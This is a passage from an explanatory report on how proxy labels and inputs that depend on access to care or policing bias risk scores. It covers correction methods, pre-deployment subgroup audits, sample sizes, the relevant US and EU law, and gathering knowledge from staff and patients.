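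They explain the rule with scores that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the label records who was arrested. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives where the police patrol heavily, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will raise their score when it should lower it.

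The theorem behind the rule compares a simple model, which predicts the label from some inputs X, with a full model that also uses Z. Measuring error as the average squared distance from the target,

error of full model − error of simple model = extra spread − 2 × agreement

*Extra spread* is the variance of the full model's predictions among people with the same X. *Agreement* is the covariance between those predictions and the target among the same people. Adding Z reduces the error only if agreement exceeds half the extra spread.

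The two spending models in the first worked example fit this formula, with need as X and group as Z. For people who need $1,000 of care, they compare as follows:

| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (need only) | $750 | $750 | 62,500 |
| Full (need and group) | $900 | $600 | 85,000 |

The correct figure is $1,000 for both groups, so the simple model is wrong by $250 for each group, while the full model is wrong by $100 for A and $400 for B. Agreement is zero because group adds no information about need once need is known. The extra spread is 150², or 22,500, which equals the difference between the two models' mean squared errors.

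A developer cannot judge an input without first judging the label. In the earlier case, the label was sound, and an input that tracked access improved the model by helping it adjust for the effect of access on past spending. The same input makes the model worse when spending is the label.

In practice, analysts can measure how an input relates to the label but not how it relates to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the policing example on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions, and arrest records cannot show which of these is right. Leaving out neighbourhood worked better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while including it worked better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

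For health care, the team used the audit's synthetic data to train two models of future cost. The full model had 150 inputs. The simple model kept only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the simple model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

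This is useful for a developer whose only label is cost, but changing the label is better. The test also counted only diagnosed illness. Removing a suspect input does not always help. When Akpinar and colleagues took health records out of their child welfare model, the disparity reversed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the target directly for a small sample of people. Even a sample too small to train a model can show which inputs to leave out.

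### When access changes and need does not

A change in access that is unrelated to need can provide evidence of how much the records depend on access. The Oregon lottery is the clearest example. Few agencies will hold a lottery, but a new bus route or an age limit can have a similar effect. Suppose a bus route opens and health spending in the district rises from $3 million a year to a steady $3.6 million. If nothing else changed, lack of transport had been preventing a sixth of the care that people now use.

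The United Kingdom invites women to breast screening every three years from age 50 to 70. Cancer risk barely changes between 49 and 51, but the chance of a mammogram jumps, so an analyst could compare women just below and just above 50 to see how much recorded cancer depends on testing. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, used the policy to check a model of who gets tested. As they expected, women aged 40 to 45 at the start of a ten-year study, many of whom would turn 50 during it, were more likely to have a mammogram than their cancer risk alone would predict.

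Differences in how staff make decisions can also provide useful variation. Suppose that a county assigns calls at random to two screeners, and the first investigates 60% while the second investigates 30%. The two receive similar calls on average, so the first screener's additional investigations show what the second is missing. Balachandar and colleagues mention randomly assigned decision-makers as one way to learn about cases with no recorded outcome.

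Like the lottery, each of these comparisons measures the effect of only one barrier. A comparison also fails if something else changed at the same time, for example if the bus route brought older residents into the district.

### Several reports of one problem

City complaint lines are unusual because their records contain evidence about access. Residents of American cities use these lines, often on the number 311, to report problems such as fallen trees and potholes. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may be less likely to call. Analysts can tell these explanations apart by using duplicate reports of the same problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that analysts cannot do this from the reports if they discard the duplicates.

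The first report establishes that a problem exists. After that, further reports show how readily people in the area report a problem that is known to be there. The team starts counting just after the first report and stops when the city inspects the site, or after a fixed period such as 100 days. Across all problems of the same type in an area,

reporting rate = further reports ÷ days of observation

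If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average time before the first report is 1 divided by the reporting rate.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 fallen branches on record and the city takes 10 days to inspect each one, which gives 1,000 days of observation per neighbourhood. In that time, residents of the first neighbourhood report the same branches another 200 times, or 0.2 times a day per branch, so a branch lies there for 5 days on average before anyone reports it. Residents of the second make 50 further reports, or 0.05 a day per branch, so the average wait is 20 days. If an unreported branch would disappear after 30 days anyway, the chance that nobody ever reports it is e^(−0.2 × 30), or 0.2%, in the first neighbourhood and e^(−0.05 × 30), or 22%, in the second. The second neighbourhood therefore had about 129 branches, 29 more than its records show.

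Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They estimated these average delays before the first report for trees of average size and similar condition and risk:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a pavement or sewer | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

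Reporting speed varied more between smaller areas, and some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. Reporting was faster in areas with higher population density, more graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents. More than 900,000 reports in Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods. Density and the share of Black residents had the same relationship with reporting speed as in New York, but some other characteristics did not.

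Comparing counts of reported problems would have been misleading. In New York, areas with higher reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded problems per tree, so an analyst who assumed that trees fail equally often everywhere could have concluded that these areas underreported problems.

Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York in August 2020, was a good test because the team knew roughly when the damage happened. When the team sorted incidents into 30 groups, estimated and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but for individual incidents it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing types of problem and areas than at estimating when a particular tree fell. In the main model, about two-thirds of incidents belonged to a class that could never receive a second report, perhaps because officials had marked the site, but the team got similar results without that feature.

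The method works for problems that strangers can see. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg say it does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to one another. Illness is also private, and a patient's five visits to a clinic are not independent reports, because the same barriers affect all of them.

### Tests that some people never get

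Medical datasets often count a person who had no test as healthy. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use the term *disparate censorship* for a difference in testing rates between groups, and *undertesting* for a difference between people with the same risk. If t is 1 for a person who had the test and 0 for anyone else,

recorded illness = true illness × t

Suppose two equally large groups each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 80 of these people in the first group and 40 in the second. The disease will look half as common in the second group. A model trained on these records may give people in the second group lower scores, and doctors who follow the scores will test them even less.

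If the second group is sicker, doctors can test the same share of both groups overall and still test a smaller share of the second group at each level of risk. Unequal testing is harmless if doctors leave out only people who do not have the disease, because the records then contain no missed cases. Chang and colleagues also prove that undertesting creates no gap in a model's performance between groups if the groups have the same characteristics and the same relationship between characteristics and illness, because the model then has no way to treat them differently.

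*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a correction that first trains a model on people who had the test and uses it to estimate the chance of illness for everyone else. It then retrains the model on the test results and the estimates together, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. In each round, it lowers the estimate most for untested people whom doctors would normally have tested, because their lack of a recorded illness is more informative. Estimates for people from an undertested group therefore stay higher.

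In one simulation, the method had an AUC of 0.79, against 0.66 for a model that counted everyone without a test as healthy. A model that ignored untested people scored 0.82 but had a larger gap between groups. Chang and Wiens also used the hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors had tested about 90% of these patients, so the team treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them under invented testing policies. The method's AUC was 0.62, against 0.63 for a model with all the diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between groups than the method did.

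The correction assumes that the recorded characteristics include everything that causes the illness, and that a patient's group affects testing but has no further effect on illness. It also does not work for people whom doctors would never test. In both experiments, the researchers knew or invented the reason tests were missing, but a hospital would not know the reason.

Balachandar and colleagues allow for causes that a doctor can see but the data do not include, such as how ill a patient looks. To make up for the missing data, they use outside knowledge of how common the disease is in the whole population and of at least one recorded characteristic that affects testing only through the patient's risk of disease.

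Their study of 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large health research database, shows how much the first piece of knowledge, the overall cancer rate, contributes. About 51% of the women had a mammogram over ten years, and about 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer, which is 1.5% of the whole group. With no information about the other 49%, the true share with cancer could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%. According to national figures it is about 2%, so the average among women with no mammogram must be about 1%. Without that national figure, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts what doctors know about the disease. It made this error because most younger women are tested only if something suggests a high risk, so those who had been tested were not typical of their age group.

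This method passed tests in simulations and against real diagnoses. Among women who had no mammogram in the original ten years but returned for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest scores had a cancer diagnosis in the later period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. But women who return may have better access to care than those who don't. If the national figure counts only diagnosed cases, it will be too low wherever many people go undiagnosed.

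### Correcting for errors in the label

When a record can be wrong in both directions, analysts can use a model of its errors. A person in good health may have high costs, and a sick person may have low ones. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, write the relationship as

recorded rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

where α is the share of people without the condition whom the label wrongly counts as having it, and β is the share of people with the condition whom it misses. Anyone who knows α and β can work backwards to the true rate.

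To find α and β, the analyst needs two *anchors*, which are known facts about the true condition of patients or the population. An anchor might come from a group of patients whom a reliable test has shown to be free of the condition, a group whose diagnosis is certain, or the rate of the condition in the population. Suppose the label wrongly counts 10% of the first group as having the condition and misses 30% of the second. A recorded rate of 40% then means a true rate of (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1 − 0.3), or 50%.

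This calculation assumes that α and β are the same for everyone who received the same decision. A proxy confounded by access violates that assumption. If poor access causes the label to miss 50% of sick people in another group, the same recorded rate of 40% means a true rate of 75%. Guerdan and colleagues say their method can handle error rates that vary between people, but the analyst then needs anchors for each group.

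A label's errors can also depend on whether a person was selected for the service. In a reanalysis of the care-management case, using high cost as the label for medical need missed 39% of people in need who were not enrolled in the programme, but only 13% of those who were. Among people without that need, it wrongly counted 37% of those not enrolled and 64% of those enrolled as being in need. Nurses who watch enrolled patients closely may arrange more care for them, so a patient's cost partly reflects earlier decisions about who got a place.

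In simulations, predictions were 73–75% accurate when the team supplied the true error rates, 65–69% accurate when the method estimated them, and 47–56% accurate with no correction. The team also used real data from the Oregon lottery and a job training trial, but randomly changed some recorded outcomes to create errors of a known size. These experiments show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but not that errors in real cost data follow the same pattern.

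### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

If nobody can measure the share of needed care that a group receives, an analyst can use *sensitivity analysis* to find out how low that share would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example of a programme that admits everyone with spending of at least $4,500, the analyst could assume that people in group A receive 90% of the care they need.

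| Share of needed care that B receives | Need in B at $4,500 | Excess over A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | none |
| 80% | 5.6 | 12.5% |
| 70% | 6.4 | 29% |
| 60% | 7.5 | 50% |

If the programme will not accept an excess of more than 20%, it can use spending only when people in B receive at least 75% of the care they need. Other evidence can help to establish whether they do. If B had no insurance and the effect were as large as in Oregon, people in B would receive about 67–72%, which is too low.

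*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides software for harder cases. The analyst draws a causal diagram that includes the suspected fault and chooses a number for its size, such as the share of labels that are wrong. The software finds the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure that fit both the data and the diagram. The analyst raises that number until the range is too wide to be useful.

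Researchers examined 14 datasets commonly used to study fairness and found at least one serious measurement fault in each. In one test, they took a model built to satisfy a fairness standard and allowed for up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the model's unfairness could then reach the maximum value of the measure. That case may be unlikely, but it shows that the original result depended on unstated assumptions.

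The most fragile measures, such as calibration checks, compare outcomes among people who receive the same prediction. The most robust measure compares how often each group is selected. But it is robust because it ignores outcomes, so it is little use for detecting a proxy confounded by access. In the care-management case, it would have been falsely reassuring.

Sensitivity analysis can give false confidence. In a reanalysis of data on reoffending, Fawkes and colleagues removed one arrow from the causal diagram, which meant assuming that errors in the label did not depend on a person's other characteristics. The range for one error rate shrank to a single number, although the data had not changed. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which ones the result depends on.

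Newer work extends this approach to people missing from the data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on a model's error in the population it is meant to serve. In tests that simulated selection from All of Us, an American health research database, the limit was reasonable even when the analyst could see only one of the five variables that determined who was in the data. When selection was modest, the limit held on average but not in every case. The method is less dependable when selection is strong, as it may be for people with very poor access.

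### What each method can establish

| Method | What it provides | What its tests used as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram | A warning about a label or input | Simulated outcomes; diagnoses in synthetic patient data |
| Leaving out inputs | A reason to drop particular inputs | Simulated offending; diagnoses in synthetic patient data |
| Change in access | The size of one barrier's effect | Real changes in use |
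| Duplicate reports | Reporting rates by area | A storm at a known time; real second reports |
| Known disease rate | Risk estimates for people without a test | Simulated data; real later diagnoses for some women |
| Correction for missing tests | Adjusted scores | Simulated data; real sepsis records with some diagnoses hidden |
| Model of label errors | Adjusted predictions | Simulated data; real trial data with altered outcomes |
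| Sensitivity analysis | A range of possible answers | Formulas that earlier researchers had derived by hand |

A causal diagram gives reliable warnings, but it flags almost every record of service use, because nearly all depend on access to some extent. A developer who rejected every flagged record would have little data left. The input rule is also limited, because it depends on a relationship with need that the developer usually has to guess.

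Duplicate reports and changes in access come closest to measuring the error and have the best real-world evidence, but they are also the hardest to find. Private needs rarely produce independent reports, and an agency cannot count on a suitable change in access happening before it launches a system.

The corrections for missing tests and label errors mostly replace one assumption with another. The developer no longer assumes that cost measures need, but does assume that certain error rates are correct or that the data include every cause of illness. This is an improvement only if the new assumption is easier to defend. A disease rate from a good population survey is easier to defend, but an error rate taken from another hospital, where patients face different barriers, may be no better than the original proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also notes that existing methods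 for correcting unfair labels rely on simplifying assumptions.

An agency can use sensitivity analysis to identify what it most needs to find out, although the analysis does not measure the error either. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with the risk of very bad outcomes when only some outcomes are on record, extends this by calculating how much each additional observation would narrow the range of possible risks, then ranking the observations by that narrowing per unit of cost. In the example with the $4,500 cut-off, the agency only has to find out whether people in B receive more or less than 75% of the care they need, and a modest survey of people near the cut-off might be enough.

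## Comparing groups before deployment

Developers who test a system for bias before launch usually run a subgroup audit. If the audit checks scores only against the recorded outcome, it will miss a proxy for need that is confounded by access, however many groups it covers. It can find the fault by checking scores against a second measure of need, provided that measure doesn't also depend on access.

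### Scores against the recorded outcome

Most audits calculate error rates for each group. A common one is *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a model flags, but in practice an auditor can count only the recorded cases. Suppose 200 people in each of two groups have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 180 of them in group A and 120 in group B. A model flags 80% of the diagnosed people in each group and none of the undiagnosed ones. The auditor would calculate a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, but the model has flagged 72% of the people with diabetes in A and 48% in B.

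Calibration checks have the same weakness, as the perfect spending model and the care-management score showed.

These checks do work when the label measures the right thing. Chicago Booth's playbook gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light absorbed by the skin and are less accurate for Black patients. Blood oxygen is the right target, so comparing errors by race reveals the problem.

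An audit of error rates can reject a good model as well as pass a bad one, because the rates can differ between groups even when nothing is wrong with the model. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) built a model of diabetes risk and assumed that screening benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. With that cut-off, the model missed 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, because more white patients have a low risk. Equalising the two rates would mean screening white patients above a 0.9% risk and Asian patients only above a 2.5% risk, so some Asian patients who would benefit from a test would go without one.

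### Need at the same score

Chicago Booth's playbook describes a comparison that can reveal a wrong label:

1. Ask what decision the score informs, and write down what the score should ideally predict.
2. Find a measure of that target other than the label.
3. Sort people into bands by score, such as tenths, and plot the average of the second measure in each band, with a separate line for each group.
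4. Test the gap statistically at the score where the decision is made, for example among the top 2% if those people get a place.

If one group's line is higher, its members have to be needier to get the same score.

The first step can take some investigation. In the playbook's illustration, staff say the score they use predicts "risk", and the analyst has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's costs. In another of the playbook's examples, a model meant to predict the onset of heart failure instead predicts whether a doctor sends an insurer the code for it.

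The decision also determines which errors matter most. Nearly every American emergency department ranks patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of the resources the patient will use. One hospital worried that the resource prediction depended on race and insurance. Because a first assessment is quick, assessing a patient who turns out to be well does much less harm than leaving a critically ill patient to wait. The hospital's emergency doctors and nurses therefore listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and analysts looked for those conditions in later diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. The index detected these conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

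This case also shows how easily an auditor can choose a poor second measure. *RISED* gives triage severity levels, nurses' ratings of acuity and deaths after discharge as examples of suitable measures. But a severity level from the Emergency Severity Index already includes a prediction of service use, a problem that deaths do not have.

RISED treats this comparison as a diagnostic that cannot block a launch, because the result depends on which measure of need the auditor chooses. It bases the pass or fail on four other kinds of test. This protects developers from being failed on a bad measure, but it also means a system with the wrong label can pass.

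Once an audit has found a gap, the developer needs to know where it comes from. One group may have more of the patients for whom the score is wrong regardless of race, or the score's errors may differ between similar patients from different groups. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, separate these explanations by sorting patients into "pockets" of people whose characteristics predict the outcome in similar ways. They tried this on the synthetic care-management data, after converting the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness. They could not detect any error overall, but the score predicted too little illness in a pocket holding a third of the data and too much elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that pocket, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it, so both explanations were partly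 right.

### Groups defined by access

Auditors usually compare groups by race, sex or income, which are indirect guides to access. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) grouped people directly by their access to care. They used surveys and linked medical records from 134,513 participants in the All of Us database. In the previous year, 42.9% of participants had had trouble affording care (the "cost-constrained" group) and 34.6% had delayed it (the "delayed" group). Zink and colleagues described people with neither problem as having "standard" care.

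They then looked for conditions that participants reported but that were missing from their medical records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the record was significantly more likely to lack the diagnosis if the person had poor access. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

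The effect is consistent but small. After adjustment for the mix of conditions, poor access lowered the chance that a reported condition was on record by about one percentage point, or two when using only the past year's records. The real effect may be larger, because people can't report illnesses they don't know they have.

Zink and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of 52,046 participants would have a new record of type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% in the cost-constrained group and 57.0% in the delayed group. Yet the AUC did not differ significantly between the groups.

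These results are compatible because AUC measures only how well a model ranks people within each group. Suppose that in a group with standard care, two people who will develop diabetes score 9 and 7, and two who will not develop it score 4 and 2. If missing diagnoses lower every score by 2 in a group with poor access, four otherwise similar people there will score 7, 5, 2 and 0. The model still ranks everyone correctly within each group, so both groups have a perfect AUC. But a clinic that contacts everyone who scores at least 6 will reach both future patients in the first group and only one in the second. Zink and colleagues also used one cut-off for everyone. Their model raised slightly fewer false alarms among people with poor access, as one would expect if those people's scores were too low.

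A second reason is that the study had few cases. Only about 310 participants (0.6%) had a new diabetes record, so a modest gap in AUC would be hard to detect. The small number of cases also makes the sensitivity figures less certain than Zink and colleagues report. They give a margin of less than one percentage point, but if half the cases were in the standard-care group, the margin for that group should be about seven points, so the nine-point gap could be partly chance. People with poor access were also younger, and a younger group would tend to have lower scores even with complete records.

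The best evidence that missing records contributed is that adding participants' self-reported conditions to the model raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4% and mostly closed the gaps between groups. Adding a variable for who had standard care helped much less.

Most hospitals don't ask patients about delayed or unaffordable care, so they would need a survey to repeat this audit. The audit's label also missed undiagnosed diabetes because it came from the same medical records as the inputs. Grouping people by access can therefore reveal faulty inputs, but testing the label also requires comparing those groups on a second measure.

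### The people each label selects

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a quicker test called AEquity, which compares the people a label selects from each group. If a label means the same thing for Black and white patients, the Black patients it marks as high-risk should resemble the white patients it marks.

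AEquity measures resemblance with an autoencoder, a program that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The analyst trains it on larger and larger samples from one group and plots how the reconstruction error falls. The shape of the curve gives a number, AEq, which is higher when the group's records are harder to learn, for example because they are more varied. The analyst repeats this for the other group and for every candidate label, then prefers the label with the smallest difference in AEq between the groups.

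Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the care-management case with 1,024 records, split equally between Black and white patients. When they used total cost to mark patients as high-risk, AEq differed between the two groups by 0.47, with a margin of 0.36 to 0.52. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of a sample size, so one group would need about 39% more records than the other. The difference was also significant with avoidable cost, but with active chronic conditions it was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity thus led to the same choice of label as the original audit, using about 3% of the data.

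A difference in AEq does not prove that a label is bad. Suppose a perfect measure of need selects equally sick people from two groups, but one group mostly has diabetes while the other has a wide mix of illnesses. The second group's records will be harder to learn, although the label is correct. A bad label can also produce no difference in AEq, because two groups can have equally varied records even when one is much sicker.

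The problem also appears in the team's test on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, an American survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. AEq differed between Black and white people by 1.00 when the label was death within one year and by 0.60 when it was death within five. Gulamali and colleagues treated the smaller difference as a reason to prefer the five-year label. But deaths are recorded whether or not the person saw a doctor, so poor access to care is unlikely to explain either difference. The longer period also changes what is being predicted, so a programme that needs to find people in immediate danger could not simply switch to it.

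AEquity can rank only the labels a developer already has. If costs, visits and diagnoses all miss the same people, the label with the smallest difference may still be badly wrong. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that, without data on access, AEquity cannot confirm that poor access caused a difference. AEquity is most useful for deciding which labels to check first against a second measure.

### When the second measure also depends on access

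Diagnoses are the easiest second measure to find, and the original care-management audit used them for its main comparison, but they also depend on access to care.

A trial in Kansas shows how much this can matter, even for people with insurance. *The Validity of Claims-Based Risk Estimation in Underinsured Populations* (2012) followed people with potentially disabling conditions who had bought insurance from the state's pool for high-risk patients. Nearly half had a deductible of $5,000 or $7,500, which they had to pay before the insurance covered most care. The trial randomly assigned some participants to insurance with no deductible, a $3 charge per service and a nurse to coordinate their care.

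The researchers measured illness with software that converts a person's age, sex and diagnosis codes into a score, where 1 is the national average. Over two years, the average score of the group with better insurance rose from 2.97 to 4.98, as if its members had become 68% sicker. The score of the group with the usual insurance did not change significantly. In a health survey, however, physical health held steady in the group with better insurance and declined in the other. Some people had reported diabetes or a history of cancer at the start but had no insurance claims for it until their cover improved.

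These figures cover only the 317 people who stayed enrolled for two years. More people dropped out of the group with the usual insurance, almost always because they could not afford it. The nurses also looked for unmet needs, and patients may have rushed to get treatment before the trial ended, so the final scores may be too high. Still, the diagnosis codes clearly followed insurance more closely than health.

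In the first worked example, people with $4,500 in spending had a need of 5 in group A and 7.5 in group B. If diagnoses capture 95% of need in A and 80% in B, the auditor will see 4.75 in A and 6 in B, a gap half its true size. If diagnoses capture 90% and 60%, the same shares as spending, the auditor will see 4.5 in both groups and conclude that the score is fair. When poor access reduces diagnoses, any gap the auditor finds is probably an underestimate, and finding no gap is weak evidence that there is none.

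Diagnoses can also be missing for reasons unrelated to access. *Insurance-Related Differences in Chronic Conditions Data Warehouse Comorbidities of Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) studied 1,158,701 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery. A government database listed chronic kidney disease for 32.3% of those in traditional Medicare and 10.5% of those in Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers, mainly because doctors send Medicare Advantage claims to the insurer and the database never receives them. After adjustment for demographics and similar factors, median survival was about ten years in both groups. When the researchers also adjusted for recorded illnesses, Medicare Advantage patients appeared to die 507 days sooner. An auditor who used this database as a second measure could find a large gap in need that does not exist.

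Measuring everyone avoids both problems. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey gives participants a blood test for diabetes and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used data on about 18,000 people from 2011 to 2018 to train a model to predict diagnoses from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They checked its predictions against a better label, which counted anyone with a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk for every group, and more so for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for white people.

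The model already used race as an input, so adding it could not repair the model. A model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on the better label, but without race, had a different fault. Among people with a predicted risk of 1%, the actual rate was about 0.5% for white people and 1.6% for Asian people. Adding race corrected those predictions because the label was sound.

The survey tested people whether or not they had a doctor. A hospital could get closer to that design by offering a test to a random sample of the people it scores, including those with few records.

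### How many people an audit needs

For an average, such as the number of illnesses at a given score, a standard rule of thumb is

people needed in each group = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where d is the gap to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level of significance. If s is 2.5 illnesses, an auditor needs 100 people in each group to detect a gap of one illness, and 400 to detect half an illness. A second measure that hides half the gap therefore quadruples the sample the audit needs.

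The people being compared must have similar scores, so an auditor needs a large sample. Suppose a programme admits the people with the top 3% of scores, and a minority group makes up 15% of those admitted. To find 100 people from that group above the cut-off, the auditor needs about 670 people above it in total, which means the system must have scored about 22,000 people. Many clinics are too small for this and would have to pool their data.

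Comparing sensitivity takes even more people, because only true cases count. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about comparing error rates, which is limited by the number of positive cases in the smaller group. The table assumes that a model finds 65% of cases in the better-served group and fewer in the other.

| Gap in sensitivity | Cases needed in each group | People in each group if 10% are cases | People in each group if 0.6% are cases |
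|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 93 | 930 | 15,500 |
| 10 points | 370 | 3,700 | 62,000 |
| 5 points | 1,470 | 14,700 | 244,000 |

By this calculation, detecting the nine-point gap that Zink and colleagues reported would take more than 400 cases in each group, but they had about 310 in total.

Finding no gap in a small audit does not show that a system is fair. Modenesi and colleagues test for a gap within a subset of the population only if each group has at least 100 people in it and, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least ten expected cases and ten expected non-cases. They report subsets that don't meet these minimums as "untested". They also state how large an error the data can rule out, which is more useful to a buyer than a "pass".

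Testing many groups creates the opposite risk. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Modenesi and colleagues avoid this by widening their margins of error to cover all the comparisons together. An agency with little data can instead choose in advance to test only one or two groups, ideally those whose access to services it has most reason to doubt.

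### What the law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in American health programmes that receive federal money. Gulamali and colleagues describe a proposal to apply this ban explicitly to clinical algorithms. The health department issued the final rule in 2024. Since May 2025 the rule has required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

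This duty would have covered the care-management score, which used age and sex. But hospitals identify tools by their inputs, and the score's fault was in its label, cost. The rule does not require hospitals to compare different groups' need at equal scores. A hospital could find that the score predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients and believe it had made a reasonable effort. It could also overlook a cost model that used none of the listed characteristics, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

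Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect and reduce them. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which is the closest the article comes to requiring them to name the target. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, however, the law does not define how developers should look for bias or how much effort is enough. In the paper's experiments, biased labels also did more harm than underrepresentation, although laws and standards put great weight on representative data.

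As of December 2026, these European duties do not yet apply. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, as Ragnedda and Ruiu note in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, which proxies the system uses and why those proxies represent the goal. Under Article 10, a developer could write that medical spending measures health need, as the makers of the care-management software assumed, and arguably meet the duty to state an assumption. A regulator or buyer would learn from that statement that the label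 was wrong only if they then asked for evidence, such as a plot of illness against score for each group.

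## Asking people who know how the records are made

A developer with no second measure of need can still ask people how the records are made. A booking clerk or a patient can often explain why a record is missing or wrong, which the data cannot show. *Elicitation* means gathering that knowledge in a structured way, ideally before anyone trains a model or sets a formula.

Patients at the English hospital trust that piloted a no-show model knew whether they had tried to cancel an appointment or ignored it, a difference missing from the booking data. In Jordan, only the applicant could explain that his electricity bills were in his landlord's name. Asking people before a model is deployed can bring out the kind of knowledge that Allegheny County's screeners used afterward to override faulty scores.

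Staff can also help a developer decide what to measure. If a clerk thinks that many no-shows are patients who tried to cancel and couldn't, the hospital can compare a month of no-shows with its phone logs. Developers can also use staff estimates in a sensitivity analysis. In the earlier example, a programme could rank people by spending only if people in group B received at least 75% of the care they needed. If community nurses estimate that share at 50% to 65%, the programme should not use spending. If they estimate it at 65% to 85%, the programme needs a survey to find out whether the share reaches 75%.

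The nurses mostly meet people who have managed to reach a service, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. A developer also has to ask people outside the service, for example at a food bank or a place of worship.

### A checklist for hospital readmission scores

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) provides questions for developers and for hospitals that use their models. Users of the checklist first define what the model predicts, how the hospital will use it and which groups it might disadvantage. They then collect the published evidence on the model and answer 11 questions about its design, data, validation and use. The result is a red, yellow or green rating for each of six sources of bias.

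The first of the checklist's 11 questions is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Wang and colleagues tried the checklist on four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and a model in the Johns Hopkins ACG system. They imagined a hospital that wanted to reduce readmissions and was worried about unfair treatment of Black patients and low-income patients. The prediction targets of all four models raised concerns, because readmission is a use of health care and depends on access as well as illness.

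The checklist also led the team to a less obvious problem with inputs. The developers of the ACG models used insurance claims, but many hospitals run the models on their own medical records. Medical records include every prescription that a doctor writes, whereas claims include only those that the patient collects. If a patient cannot afford her medicine, the prescription will appear in her medical records but not in her claims. Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions on average, so switching from claims to medical records could affect their scores differently from those of other patients.

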